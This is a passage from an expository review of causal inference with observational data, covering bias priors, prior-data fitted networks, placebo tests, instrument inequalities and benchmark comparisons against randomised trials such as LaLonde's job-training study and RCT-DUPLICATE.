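With τ = 10, increasing the records from 2,000 patients to 200,000 raises their weight only from 32 to 33 per cent.

Pepinsky (2018), in *Bias, Learning, and Observational Research*, recalls that political scientists took the essay as an argument that they should all do experiments, and suspects that more people have cited it than read it. *RCTs versus observational research* objects that the model allows for hidden confounders in observational studies but ignores the main weakness of experiments, which is that their results may not apply to other people and places. A second bias term can represent this. If the trial's patients differ from the hospital's,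 the trial result may also be biased, and giving that bias a standard deviation of 10 points raises the weight on the records from 32 to 59 per cent.

Researchers also know something about the bias. In the hospital, the bounds alone limit it to between −40 and +60 points. But an analyst who knew only those limits, and considered every value between them equally likely, would end up with nearly the trial's answer, because the whole plausible range of the trial's result lies inside the bounds. To give the records much weight, the analyst needs a reason to believe that small biases are more likely than large ones, such as knowing that the doctors had little information on which to base their choices.

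Green later returned to the problem with three other researchers in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026). They write that the obstacle is ignorance of how the biases are distributed, not observational data as such. They considered whether many observational studies of the same effect could reveal that distribution. If the biases average out to zero, the combined estimate approaches the truth as studies accumulate. But they see no good reason to assume that the biases average out. If doctors everywhere tend to treat milder cases, for example, the biases will mostly be in the same direction.

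Estimating the average bias from the same studies doesn't help, because only the average of effect plus bias can be estimated from them. Wu and colleagues prove that the combined estimate then equals the experimental estimate. The standard method for fitting such a prior also treats the estimated average bias as known, so the reported uncertainty shrinks. With 25 studies like the hospital's, the standard deviation would fall from 7.1 to about 2.0 points while the estimate remained at 5.

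### Networks trained on simulated causal systems

Since 2025, researchers have built neural networks that take a whole observational dataset as input and return an estimated effect with a measure of uncertainty. They adapted *prior-data fitted networks* (PFNs), which were originally designed for prediction. To train one, researchers write a simulator that generates causal systems and draws a dataset from each. They know the true effect in each system because the simulator defines it. The network takes a dataset and assigns probabilities to possible values of the effect, and training adjusts it to put more probability on the true value.

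The simulator therefore acts as the prior. Suppose it generates World 1 in 60 per cent of cases, World 2 in 30 per cent and World 3 in 10 per cent. A well-trained network given the hospital's records should assign those probabilities to effects of +20, 0 and −10. If the designers change the mix to 20, 40 and 40, a network trained on the new mix should assign those probabilities instead, although the records are the same. Each network would be perfectly calibrated on new cases from its own simulator, meaning that its probabilities would match how often each effect was the true one.

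*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) trains such a network entirely on simulated systems in which exchangeability and positivity hold. The simulator takes a table of data, selects some columns as background characteristics, and assigns treatment with probabilities that depend only on those characteristics. The paper proves that an estimator of this type finds the true effects in the limit only if its prior excludes cases where the data don't determine them. The intervals therefore leave out hidden confounding, as if τ were zero. For the hospital's table, a network with this prior should give an estimate of about 20 points with a narrow interval in all three worlds.

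CausalPFN had the best average rank for error in estimating individual effects across 310 tasks from three standard collections. Computing that error requires the true individual effects, which only simulated outcomes provide, so the result is evidence of good estimation when exchangeability holds. Checking whether its intervals are calibrated also requires known effects.

In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) instead included systems with hidden confounders. They trained a network to predict the outcome of an intervention from observational data, then tested it on more than 1,000 synthetic datasets, including a set in which a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to determine from the data. On that set, the network's predictions were widely spread, and its intervals contained the outcomes about as often as they should have. Where the data did determine the effect, its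 intervals were slightly too wide.

This shows that a network can learn to widen its intervals when confounding is possible. But the test systems' parameters came from the same kind of simulation as the training data, so the calibration results don't show whether real confounding is as strong or as common as in the simulations. Robertson and colleagues also used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school admissions, but computed the "true" answers from causal diagrams widely accepted for those data. They acknowledge that performance depends on how well the simulated systems match real ones.

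Researchers disagree about whether Do-PFN's wider intervals are an advantage. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) excludes it from its analysis because it "overestimates uncertainty" by allowing for effects that the data cannot determine. That criticism is fair if exchangeability holds, but if it doesn't, the extra width is the only part of the interval that allows for the failure. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) criticises existing networks for being unable to distinguish real effects from confounded associations, but in cases like the hospital's, no network could do so from the records alone, however it was trained. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) uses prior-data fitted networks for sensitivity analysis instead.

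### Judgement and accuracy

None of this contradicts the claim by Hernán and his co-authors, which concerns what the data alone can show. Greenland stressed that the results of multiple-bias modelling depend on the priors wherever the data cannot determine the biases. The disagreement is over whether an interval that depends on judgement counts as a measure of accuracy.

Bayesians can point out that reading the ordinary interval as a range for the effect also requires judgement. The variance formula gives that interval when m and τ are both zero, which means being certain that there is no bias. Hardly anyone who knows how hospitals work would claim that, so an openly subjective interval of 0 to 40 points may describe what is known better than an apparently objective one of 16 to 24.

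A probability is also more useful than a bound for making decisions. Suppose side effects make the treatment worthwhile only if it raises the recovery rate by at least 10 points. An analyst who centres the bias on zero with a standard deviation of 10 would put the probability of a rise that large at 84 per cent. The ordinary analysis would make it nearly certain, and the bounds of −40 to +60 would give no probability.

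But the analyst who expects an upward bias of 15 points would put the same probability at 31 per cent. Nobody can check these two probabilities against outcomes, as one can with weather forecasts, and they would still be 84 and 31 per cent after data from 200,000 patients.

The interval therefore measures how uncertain a particular analyst is, for reasons that others can examine and dispute. It would also describe the method's accuracy if the prior matched the actual spread of biases in similar studies. Wu and colleagues propose estimating that spread from studies of treatments known to have no effect, where any result other than zero must come from bias or chance.

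## Whether passing a test supports a causal estimate

An analyst can also check a single estimate with a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with a treatment known to have no effect. Researchers mostly agree that a result clearly different from zero is a reason to distrust the original estimate, but they disagree about how strongly passing the test supports it.

Data alone cannot show that exchangeability is false, so every test of it relies on a further assumption. How much passing such a test supports a causal estimate depends largely on whether that assumption is true.

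### Placebo outcomes and treatments

Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen popularised placebo tests in epidemiology in 2010 under the name *negative controls*. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate their two conditions for a placebo outcome. The treatment must not affect it, and it must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest, including the same hidden confounders. If the second condition fails, the placebo analysis could be free of bias while the main analysis is badly biased.

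*A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) describes a study in which diarrhoea was slightly more common at higher concentrations of E. coli. Respiratory symptoms, which E. coli should not cause, were also more common by a similar amount, so at least part of the association with diarrhoea probably comes from confounding.

A placebo outcome could also reveal the error in World 2, where the treatment is useless and doctors gave it more often to mild cases. Suppose the hospital knows which patients had also been admitted the year before. The treatment cannot have affected those earlier admissions. If 10 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe cases had an earlier admission, then so did 16 per cent of treated patients and 24 per cent of untreated patients. With 2,000 patients, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect this difference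 more than 99 per cent of the time.

But suppose the figures are 10 per cent for mild cases and 12 per cent for severe ones. The difference between treated and untreated patients is then 0.8 points, which the test would detect about 9 per cent of the time. The main estimate is still 20 points too high. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that the placebo analysis can have a small bias when the main analysis has a large one, and that two opposing biases can cancel, so that the test is passed.

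A correct estimate can also fail the test. If doctors tend to treat patients they know from an earlier admission, and earlier admissions are unrelated to recovery, the placebo test will show a difference that does not bias the main comparison.

A good placebo outcome therefore has to test for a particular suspected bias. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives the example of COVID-19 infections among American veterans in the first ten days after vaccination, before the vaccine can have any effect. If vaccinated people were more cautious than others, they would probably have had fewer infections in those ten days too. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* includes a much weaker check, which compares people who got a flu vaccine on odd days with people who got one on even days. Hardly any confounder differs between those two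 groups. The check could reveal a fault in the data or the code, but it would almost certainly pass even if the main comparison were badly confounded.

Analysts can replace the treatment or the population instead of the outcome. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) discusses a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of whether Russian television news influenced Ukraine's 2014 election. Places with better reception of the news channels voted more for pro-Russian parties, but they might have done so anyway. Peisakhin and Rozenas found no such pattern for the reception of Russian sports channels, or among Ukrainians with satellite television, who didn't depend on the local signal.

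The sports test assumes that sport does not affect votes and that whatever might confound news reception would also affect sports reception. The satellite test assumes similar confounding among satellite owners, which Eggers and colleagues doubt because owners may be richer and more mobile. Piccininni and Stensrud (2024), in *Using Negative Control Populations to Assess Unmeasured Confounding and Direct Effects*, argue that suitable populations are available in many settings, including studies of infectious diseases.

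Some placebo tests check whether an interval is too narrow. One analysis concluded that shark attacks reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916, with a p-value of about 0.01. Eggers and colleagues report that Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks and found a significant "effect" in 27 per cent of them. A valid test would find one in about 5 per cent. Voting in coastal and inland counties evidently often diverges for other reasons.

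### A second control group

Another option is to compare the untreated patients with a second untreated group, such as the hospital's patients from the year before the treatment became available. The treatment cannot explain a difference between the groups, because neither received it. This comparison reveals the problem in World 2, where 40 per cent of this year's untreated patients recover, compared with 50 per cent of last year's patients, who include the usual share of mild cases.

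This comparison works only if the two groups differ in the hidden confounder. At a neighbouring hospital where doctors also left mostly severe cases untreated, the untreated patients would have the same 40 per cent recovery rate, and the comparison would pass. A gap could also have a cause other than confounding, such as a change in nursing since last year.

If the analyst assumes that nothing else changed, they can use last year's records to estimate the treatment's effect as well as to test the original estimate. Under that assumption, 50 per cent of all this year's patients would have recovered without the treatment. In the untreated half, 40 per cent recovered, so 60 per cent of the treated half would have recovered without treatment. Since 60 per cent of them recovered with it, the treatment did not change their recovery rate. Eggers and colleagues note that the conditions that make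 a placebo test informative often also justify another method that does not need the assumption under test.

### An inequality for instruments

Some studies rely on an *instrument*, a variable that changes who gets the treatment, has no other effect on the outcome, and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. For example, a hospital might send each new patient to whichever of two wards has a free bed. If the wards' doctors prescribe differently, the ward could serve as an instrument.

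Economists long thought that data could not test whether something is a valid instrument. Pearl, in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (1995), showed that data can sometimes rule one out. Suppose the wards have these results:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 70% | 35% |
| Treated, did not recover | 10% | 45% |
| Untreated, recovered | 10% | 10% |
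| Untreated, did not recover | 10% | 10% |

If the ward is a valid instrument, 70 per cent of all patients would get the treatment and recover in ward A, and 45 per cent would get the treatment and not recover in ward B. No patient can belong to both groups, because the same treatment would then have different results for that patient in the two wards. But the two groups add up to 115 per cent of patients, so the ward is not a valid instrument. Perhaps ward A has better nurses or gets milder cases.

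In general, for each treatment x, a valid instrument z must satisfy

Σ max P(x, y | z) ≤ 1

where the sum is over the outcomes y and the maximum is over the values of the instrument.

Suppose ward B's first two figures were 55 and 25 per cent instead. The sum would be 70 + 25 = 95 per cent, so the wards would pass the test, even though better nursing in ward A could still explain the difference. Pearl says the inequality can "screen out very bad would-be instruments", not that it catches every violation.

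A stricter test is possible if we assume that one ward treats everyone the other would treat, and perhaps some others. Both wards treat 80 per cent of patients, so they would have to treat the same people, and those people could not recover at different rates. The wards would fail this test, but possibly because the new assumption is false.

The inequality is most useful for yes-or-no variables. *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012) reports that it is exact when the instrument, treatment and outcome each have two values, but can miss detectable violations when the instrument has three values. With a continuous treatment, such as a dose, there is no constraint to test.

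### Comparing hospitals

An analyst with data from several hospitals might compare the estimated effects and suspect confounding if they differ. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) points out that this works only if the true effect is the same at every hospital. Otherwise, the estimates may differ because the treatment helps some hospitals' patients more.

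Their alternative allows the effect to vary. It assumes faithfulness, that the hospitals share one causal diagram, and that the things that differ between them, such as the mix of patients and the doctors' habits, vary independently. Under these assumptions, once we know a patient's own treatment and measured characteristics, another patient's treatment at the same hospital should not help us predict the first patient's outcome. If it does, there is a hidden confounder.

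For example, a second hospital might have World 2's useless treatment and the same prescribing habits, but 80 per cent mild cases instead of half. It would treat 62 per cent of its patients, compared with 50 per cent at the first hospital. Recovery rates would be 70 per cent for treated patients and 57 per cent for untreated ones, up from 60 and 40. Across many such hospitals, those that treated more of their patients would have higher recovery rates even among the untreated, because they would have a larger share of mild cases.

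In simulations, the procedure usually detected hidden confounding, especially when the bias was large. But if hospitals with better nursing also treat a larger share of their patients, the same pattern can appear even when there is no hidden confounder among patients within a hospital. The procedure can also miss real confounding, as in the earlier example of two hospitals whose recovery rates matched although they treated different shares of their patients.

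### Automated refutation checks

Software can now run a series of checks on any estimate. Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021), in *DoWhy*, present a widely used program that includes the following:

- replace the treatment with random numbers, which should reduce the estimated effect to about zero;
- replace the outcome with random numbers, which should do the same;
- add a random variable as if it were a confounder, which should leave the estimate unchanged;
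- repeat the analysis on random subsets or resamples of the data, which should give similar estimates.

The hospital's 20-point estimate would normally pass all of these checks in all three worlds, because each check starts from the same table. A random treatment is unrelated to severity, so its estimated effect is close to zero however badly severity confounds the real treatment's estimate. DoWhy calls this a placebo treatment, but the Russian sports channels were a different kind of placebo, chosen because they might share the news channels' confounding.

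These checks assume only that the software and the estimation method should give sensible results on altered data. They can expose programming errors and unstable estimates, but not a hidden confounder. DoWhy can also run a sensitivity analysis by simulating a hidden confounder of a chosen strength.

Sharma and colleagues are open about these limits, and describe their aim as filtering out models that fail necessary conditions.

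### What a pass is worth

Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how much a test result should change our beliefs. Suppose that 500 studies are sound and 500 are badly biased, and that the test fails 5 per cent of the sound studies and 60 per cent of the biased ones. Then 475 sound studies and 200 biased studies pass, so a study that passes has a 475/675 chance of being sound, or about 70 per cent. A study that fails has a 25/325 chance of being sound, or about 8 per cent.

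The pass is therefore worth something, but much less than the failure. Its value depends heavily on how often biased studies fail:

| Share of biased studies that fail | Chance that a study that passes is sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% |

The 5 per cent is the significance level the analyst chose, and it is correct if the placebo analysis has no effect and no biases of its own. Eggers and colleagues explain that the 60 per cent depends instead on the process assumed to produce the bias, and they recommend judging roughly whether it is high or low rather than trying to calculate it.

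In the example with earlier admissions, this rate was over 99 per cent if severity strongly affected earlier admissions, and about 9 per cent if it barely did. If we started from even odds between World 1 and World 2, a pass would make us more than 99 per cent sure of World 1 in the first case and 51 per cent sure in the second. The hospital can't tell from its records which case applies, because it never recorded severity. If it had, it could have adjusted for severity and would not have needed the test.

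Passing several tests can be stronger evidence than passing one. Passing two tests with the same error rates would raise the chance that a study is sound from 50 to 85 per cent if the tests' errors were independent. But if two placebo outcomes are both unrelated to the same confounder, neither test will detect it. Selective reporting also makes a pass weaker evidence. If every team ran two independent tests and reported only one that passed, the chance that a study with a reported pass was sound would be 61 per cent instead of 70.

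A pass can also mislead if the placebo estimate is imprecise. Suppose the main estimate is 10 points and the placebo estimate is 7, each with a standard error of 4. Only the main estimate is statistically significant, so the study passes. Yet a bias of 7 points, or even 10, would fit the placebo result well.

Some analysts use the size of placebo results instead of classifying each test as a pass or fail. Gazvoda (2026), in *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance*, proposes using these results in a Bayesian model to correct the estimate and adjust its uncertainty. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues had earlier used dozens of negative controls to estimate how biases are distributed. An analyst could use that distribution as the prior for the bias in the main analysis. The accuracy of the resulting interval would depend on the assumption that the biases in the controls resemble the bias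 in the main analysis, which Bots and colleagues say cannot be verified.

### Testing against a randomised trial

A randomised trial should be a stronger test because it does not depend on finding a suitable placebo. In *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, Liu and Xie (2025) propose comparing the average effect in a trial with the estimate from observational data. If the two don't differ significantly, they consider it reasonable to assume there is no hidden confounding.

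The small trial in the previous section, with 100 patients in each group, estimated an effect of 5 points, while the records gave 20. The difference is just significant, so the records fail the test. With half as many patients in the trial and similar recovery rates, the same difference would not be significant, and the records would pass. Even a large trial might miss errors that cancel out. If the records overstated the effect by 20 points for half the patients and understated it by 20 for the rest, the averages would agree.

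Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, ask what a trial can establish about the error for each kind of person. Let x stand for a person's measured characteristics, τ(x) for the true average effect among people with those characteristics, and ω̂(x) for the estimate from observational data. The error to correct is

Δ(x) = τ(x) − ω̂(x)

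An analyst wants to show that the error Δ(x) stays within stated limits, say −5 to +5 points, for essentially every x. The analyst can test this in two ways. In a *falsification test*, the analyst assumes that the error is within the limits and looks for evidence that it isn't. In an *equivalence test*, the analyst assumes that the error goes outside the limits somewhere and looks for evidence that it doesn't. Regulators use equivalence tests to decide whether a generic drug works like the original.

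A trial can show that the error in an observational estimate is outside the assumed limits. If the records imply a 20-point benefit for people around 50, and a large trial clearly shows harm in that age group, the error must be outside those limits. But no test can detect every violation, and a pass may only mean that the trial was too small to detect one.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that equivalence testing cannot give the analyst the desired confirmation of the limits without further assumptions. Any test that confirms the limits at most 5 per cent of the time when they are false also confirms them at most 5 per cent of the time when they are true, so it is no better than ignoring the data and confirming them at random 5 per cent of the time.

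The proof adds narrow spikes to the error:

1. Start with a population in which the error is within the limits for everyone.
2. Pick a very narrow range of some continuous characteristic, such as a tiny range of blood pressure that includes one person in a million.
3. Change the treatment's effect in that range so that the error there is far outside the limits. The claim is now false.
4. Run a trial of 2,000 people in each population. The chance that the trial includes anyone from the altered range is at most 0.2 per cent, so the two trials will almost always look the same.
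5. The test may confirm the limits in the altered population at most 5 per cent of the time, so it can do so in the original population at most 5.2 per cent of the time. Narrowing the range brings this as close to 5 per cent as we like.

A larger trial doesn't remove the problem, because for any trial size there is a narrower spike. The same argument applies to measures of hidden confounding such as Γ. A trial can show that the confounding has at least a certain strength, but it can't put a useful upper limit on that strength without further assumptions.

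The theorem is about the effect on each kind of person, not the average effect. A spike that affects one person in a million can change an average recovery rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The trial can therefore estimate the average effect in its own population, and a large enough trial could confirm that the records' average error in that population is below 5 points, but it would then have measured the average effect itself. The proof also requires a characteristic that can be divided into ever narrower ranges. If only sex and three age groups mattered, and each combination was common, a large trial could check every combination.

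An analyst can rule out spikes by again assuming smoothness, this time that the error changes gradually between similar people. Fawkes and colleagues express this assumption with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar values. If the assumption holds, their bounds contain the true effects with high probability, even for people unlike those in the trial.

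Assuming smoothness is often reasonable, since a drug rarely works at one blood pressure and fails at a slightly higher one. But the analyst also has to decide how smooth the error is. In a simulation that satisfied the assumption, with ten characteristics and a trial of 1,000 people, the method's nominal 95% credible intervals contained the true effect 78.5% of the time. The theoretical guarantee applies to separate, wider bounds.

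### Partial support or only a filter

The theorem is compatible with treating a pass as partial support. It rules out a test that limits false confirmations in every possible population, including those with extremely narrow spikes. A Bayesian who considers such spikes very improbable can still learn from a trial that finds no error. Eggers and colleagues likewise argue that a pass is evidence for an analysis whenever biased studies fail the test more often than sound ones.

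*A confounding bridge approach* applies this reasoning to a study in which acute stress appeared to raise deaths from heart disease but not from cancer, and treats the cancer result as evidence against confounding. That inference seems reasonable for confounders such as poverty, which affect deaths from both diseases. It is weaker for confounders that act within days, such as disrupted medical care, which could kill heart patients without changing cancer deaths much.

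Others treat the tests only as a way to rule out biased procedures. The paper with the COVID-19 vaccine example says that passing a negative control test does not guarantee a causal interpretation. Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that no finite sample can prove that a placebo association is exactly zero, and that even a precise result near zero may not mean that the main estimate has little bias.

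The disagreement is largely about how much researchers know about the biases they suspect. If they can name the likely confounder and show from other studies that it strongly affects the placebo outcome, passing the test is good evidence against bias from that confounder. It is little evidence against bias from confounders that nobody thought of, and it does not quantify the error in the estimate.

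Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3 per cent explained why the control should share the biases of the main analysis. Readers of the other papers have to guess whether a biased study would have failed the negative-control test 10 per cent of the time or 90 per cent.

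## Whether past agreement with experiments shows that a new estimate is accurate

Analysts can also judge an estimate by the past record of the method that produced it. In a benchmark study, researchers use observational data to estimate an effect that a randomised experiment has already measured, then compare the two results. If a method repeatedly comes close to the experimental result, that seems a reason to trust it where no experiment exists. The strength of that reason depends on how often methods have come close and on whether the errors in past studies resemble the error in the new one.

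### A job-training experiment as the answer key

The best-known benchmark study is LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). It used data from a 1970s American programme that gave paid work and counselling to women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. The organisers chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. In LaLonde's data, the programme raised later earnings by $886 a year for men and $851 for women, in 1982 dollars.

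LaLonde then replaced the experiment's control group with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). Some of his comparison groups included most working-age adults in a survey, while others included only people who resembled the trainees, such as women on welfare who had no job.

After adjustment for all the measured variables, the estimated effects for men ranged from −$1,228 to +$1,466 across six comparison groups, and four of the six were negative. The estimates for women ranged from −$99 to +$2,919 across eight groups. A method that also modelled who joined the programme usually came closer to the experimental results, but its estimates for men still ranged from −$1,333 to +$213. Imbens and Xu note that goodness-of-fit tests did little to show which models agreed with the experiment.

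Checking whether groups had similar earnings before the programme could lead researchers to accept an inaccurate estimate or reject an accurate one. One comparison group of 118 women who had been on welfare and out of work had earned almost the same as the trainees before the programme, and several regression models gave similar answers. But the estimated effect was about $2,900, roughly $2,100 above the experimental result. Another group gave an estimate of $870, only $19 from the experimental result. LaLonde writes that few economists would have reported it, because that group's adjusted earnings had been about $1,500 higher than the trainees' before the programme.

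### An extra year of earnings

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, argued that the problem lay partly in the data. People often enrol in training after an unusually bad year, so one year of past earnings can be a poor guide to what they normally earn. Dehejia and Wahba kept only the men whose 1974 earnings they could establish, which left 185 trainees and 260 controls. The experimental effect in this group was $1,794. They then used propensity scores to compare the trainees only with similar people from the surveys, and their estimates were much closer to the experimental result than LaLonde's had been.

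Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that such estimates depended heavily on the variables in the propensity score and on the sample of trainees. Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that they had applied models built for one sample to other samples. He chose a new model for each sample, looking only at whether it made the matched groups similar in their measured characteristics and not at the outcomes:

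| Trainees | Experiment | Matched to CPS | Matched to PSID | Range with models built for other samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde's sample | $886 | $880 | $863 | −$1,419 to $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's sample | $1,794 | $1,589 | $1,869 | $1,283 to $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd's sample | $2,717 | $2,705 | $2,711 | −$77 to $1,494 |

Four of the six matched estimates are within $25 of the experimental estimate, although their standard errors range from about $800 to $1,500. Even an unbiased method would rarely produce estimates that close, so some of the agreement must be luck.

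Dehejia argued that a careful researcher would reject some of the six estimates, those for LaLonde's and for Smith and Todd's samples, because the last column shows that small changes to the model alter them so much. On this view, matching is useful because an analyst can tell when it isn't working. This was mostly true here, but Dehejia also tried the ten models with the best BIC among those that balanced the groups. For Smith and Todd's sample, the estimates from these models varied less but were still about $1,000 too low.

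### Nine methods that agree with one another

Imbens and Xu returned to these data with nine methods, ranging from ordinary regression to machine learning. They first dropped trainees and survey members who had no close counterpart. Their *Online Supplementary Materials for Imbens and Xu (2025)* contain the estimated average gains for the remaining trainees:

| Trainees and comparison survey | Experiment | Range of the nine estimates |
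|---|---|---|
| Dehejia and Wahba's men, CPS | $1,911 | $1,398 to $2,138 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's men, PSID | $306 | −$2,038 to −$1,429 |
| LaLonde's men, CPS | $802 | −$604 to −$330 |
| LaLonde's men, PSID | $569 | −$4,688 to −$3,153 |

In the third row, the nine estimates are within $300 of one another, but all are more than $1,100 below the experimental result. Every method adjusts for the same variables and assumes exchangeability, so a missing confounder moves all nine in the same direction. The samples are small and most standard errors are several hundred dollars or more, so chance accounts for some of the gaps.

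Only the first row looks like a success, and its sample fails a placebo test. The programme could not have affected earnings in 1975, before it began, yet the nine methods estimated that it had lowered them by between $1,231 and $1,689. Imbens and Xu had to leave 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment for this test, so the failure may mean only that these variables are important confounders, which the main analysis does adjust for. Even so, an analyst without the experimental result would have had good reason to distrust an estimate that was roughly right.

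Imbens and Xu call this combination of trainees and survey an apparent outlier, and they suspect that its popularity as a test case has given researchers "a false sense of confidence". These methods look far better in the first row alone than in all four rows together.

### One Windows feature and two outcomes

The job-training samples are small, and the survey members differ greatly from the trainees. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) uses data with neither problem. For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6 per cent of about 435,000 devices. The paper compares this experiment with observational data on about 445,000 similar devices over the same two weeks. On 4.5 per cent of these, users had turned on the feature themselves.

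They estimated the feature's effect on two measures of how well a device performed. One was a general measure, and the other was the measure that Microsoft had designed the feature to change. The devices, the background variables and the methods were the same for both:

| | General measure | Targeted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the experiment | +0.210 | 43% fall |
| Best observational estimate | +0.206 | 54% fall |
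| Robustness value | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| Difference between the two untreated groups | 0.005 (p = 0.71) | 0.004 (p = 0.89) |
| Prediction from background variables, feature on | 13% of variation explained | AUC of 0.54 |

For the general measure, the unadjusted difference between devices with and without the feature was 1.21. It fell to 0.55 when Young and Dillon dropped the third of devices whose users were least likely to opt in, and to 0.206 when they also adjusted for usage, hardware and other variables. The standard errors are 0.056 for this estimate and 0.077 for the experiment, so the difference between the two has a margin of error of about 0.19. A bias of 0.1, about half the size of the effect, could therefore easily have gone undetected.

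The success also depended on details of the analysis. Young and Dillon tuned their prediction models carefully and averaged many runs. When they used a random forest, a common machine-learning method, with its default settings, the estimate was −55.

For the targeted measure, all five of Young and Dillon's methods gave estimates far from the experimental result and barely improved on the unadjusted comparison. They suspect a hidden confounder that affects only this measure. Another possible reason is that the users who opted in and the devices in the experiment had somewhat different treatments, which would violate consistency. Those users had turned the feature on before the two weeks began, perhaps months before in some cases, whereas devices in the experiment had only just received it.

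The usual sensitivity check rated the incorrect estimate as more robust than the correct one. With the settings Young and Dillon used, a hidden confounder would have to explain only 1.3 per cent of the remaining variation in treatment and outcome to reduce the correct estimate to zero, compared with 74.8 per cent for the incorrect one. This happened because the check measures distance from zero, and the effect on the targeted measure is very large. An analyst who wanted to know only whether the feature lowered the targeted measure would have been right to feel reassured.

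Asking about the size of the effect wouldn't have helped much either. A hidden confounder as strong as device usage, the strongest measured confounder, would have moved the estimated fall by only about one percentage point, while the actual error was 11 points.

The placebo comparison matched about 424,000 devices without the feature in the experiment against about as many in the observational data, and showed no difference on either measure. But Microsoft had drawn the experimental devices from those whose users had not opted in. Neither group in the comparison had chosen the feature, so it could not reveal what was unusual about the people who had.

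The only warning sign was that the background variables barely predicted the targeted measure. An AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen device with the outcome above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Young and Dillon recommend paying attention to such results, because variables that don't predict an outcome are unlikely to include its main confounders. But poor prediction is only weak evidence that an estimate is wrong. An outcome may be unpredictable because it is random, like a coin toss, in which case it has no confounders. The same variables left 87 per cent of the variation in the general measure unexplained, yet the estimate for that measure was accurate.

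For the targeted measure, the observational estimates ranked the groups of devices by the size of the feature's effect in the same order as the experiment did. In the group with the largest effect, the experiment showed a fall of 46 points and the observational estimate was 56. In the group with the smallest, the figures were 23 and 41. A company that could offer the feature to only some users would have chosen the right ones from the observational estimates. But those estimates overstated the fall by 10 points in the first group and almost 19 in the second, so an analyst who measured the bias in one group could not have used it to correct the estimate for the other.

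### Hormone therapy and drug trials

In a well-known case from medicine, a randomised trial contradicted an observational estimate. In 2000, Grodstein and colleagues reported that American nurses taking hormones after menopause had about 40 per cent less coronary heart disease than those who had never taken them. Two years later, the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of 16,608 women, found that heart disease was 29 per cent more common among women assigned to a combination of oestrogen and progestin.

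Many people blamed confounding, since women who took hormones tended to be wealthier and healthier. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, found that the design of the analysis also mattered. In the trial, the extra risk was greatest in the first year. A study that compares current users with other women misses many of these early cases, because women who had a heart attack soon after starting may have died or stopped taking the hormones.

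A reanalysis treated the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. In the first two years, heart disease was 42 per cent more common among women who started hormones, and over the whole follow-up it was 4 per cent less common. Both estimates were imprecise, but they were much closer to the trial's result than the original estimate of a 40 per cent reduction.

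Agreement with a past trial supports designing observational studies like trials. It is weaker evidence about how accurate such a study would be on a new question, because the researchers already knew the trial's result. Even honest analysts may stop looking for mistakes once their answer matches the trial's.

A more systematic project, RCT-DUPLICATE, imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the trial results and the database results. The database estimate was inside the trial's 95% interval in 66 per cent of cases. That figure should be compared with about 83 per cent, which is how often one study's estimate would be inside the other's 95% interval if both studies were unbiased and equally precise.

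Agreement was much better for the 16 trials that could be imitated closely using claims data. The correlation was 0.93, and 88 per cent of the estimates were inside the trial's interval, about as many as one would expect without any bias. For the other 16 trials, the correlation was 0.53. Some features of those trials, such as treatment that began in hospital, could not be reproduced with claims data, so some of the disagreement may come from slight differences in the question studied rather than from confounding.

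This is the best evidence that observational studies of drugs can be accurate, but it has limits. A high correlation does not rule out bias, since estimates that were all twice the true size would correlate perfectly with the truth. Wang and colleagues also used a post hoc analysis to divide the trials into those that the observational studies imitated closely and those they imitated less closely. An analyst can judge in advance how closely a new study could imitate a trial, but we would need another set of trials to confirm that this judgement predicts accuracy so well.

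### Advertisements on Facebook

Facebook's records on its users are much more detailed than insurance claims, and the company runs many experiments that withhold an advertisement from a random group of users. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) used 15 of these experiments to test observational methods. The methods usually overestimated the effect of the advertisements. In half of the studies, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three.

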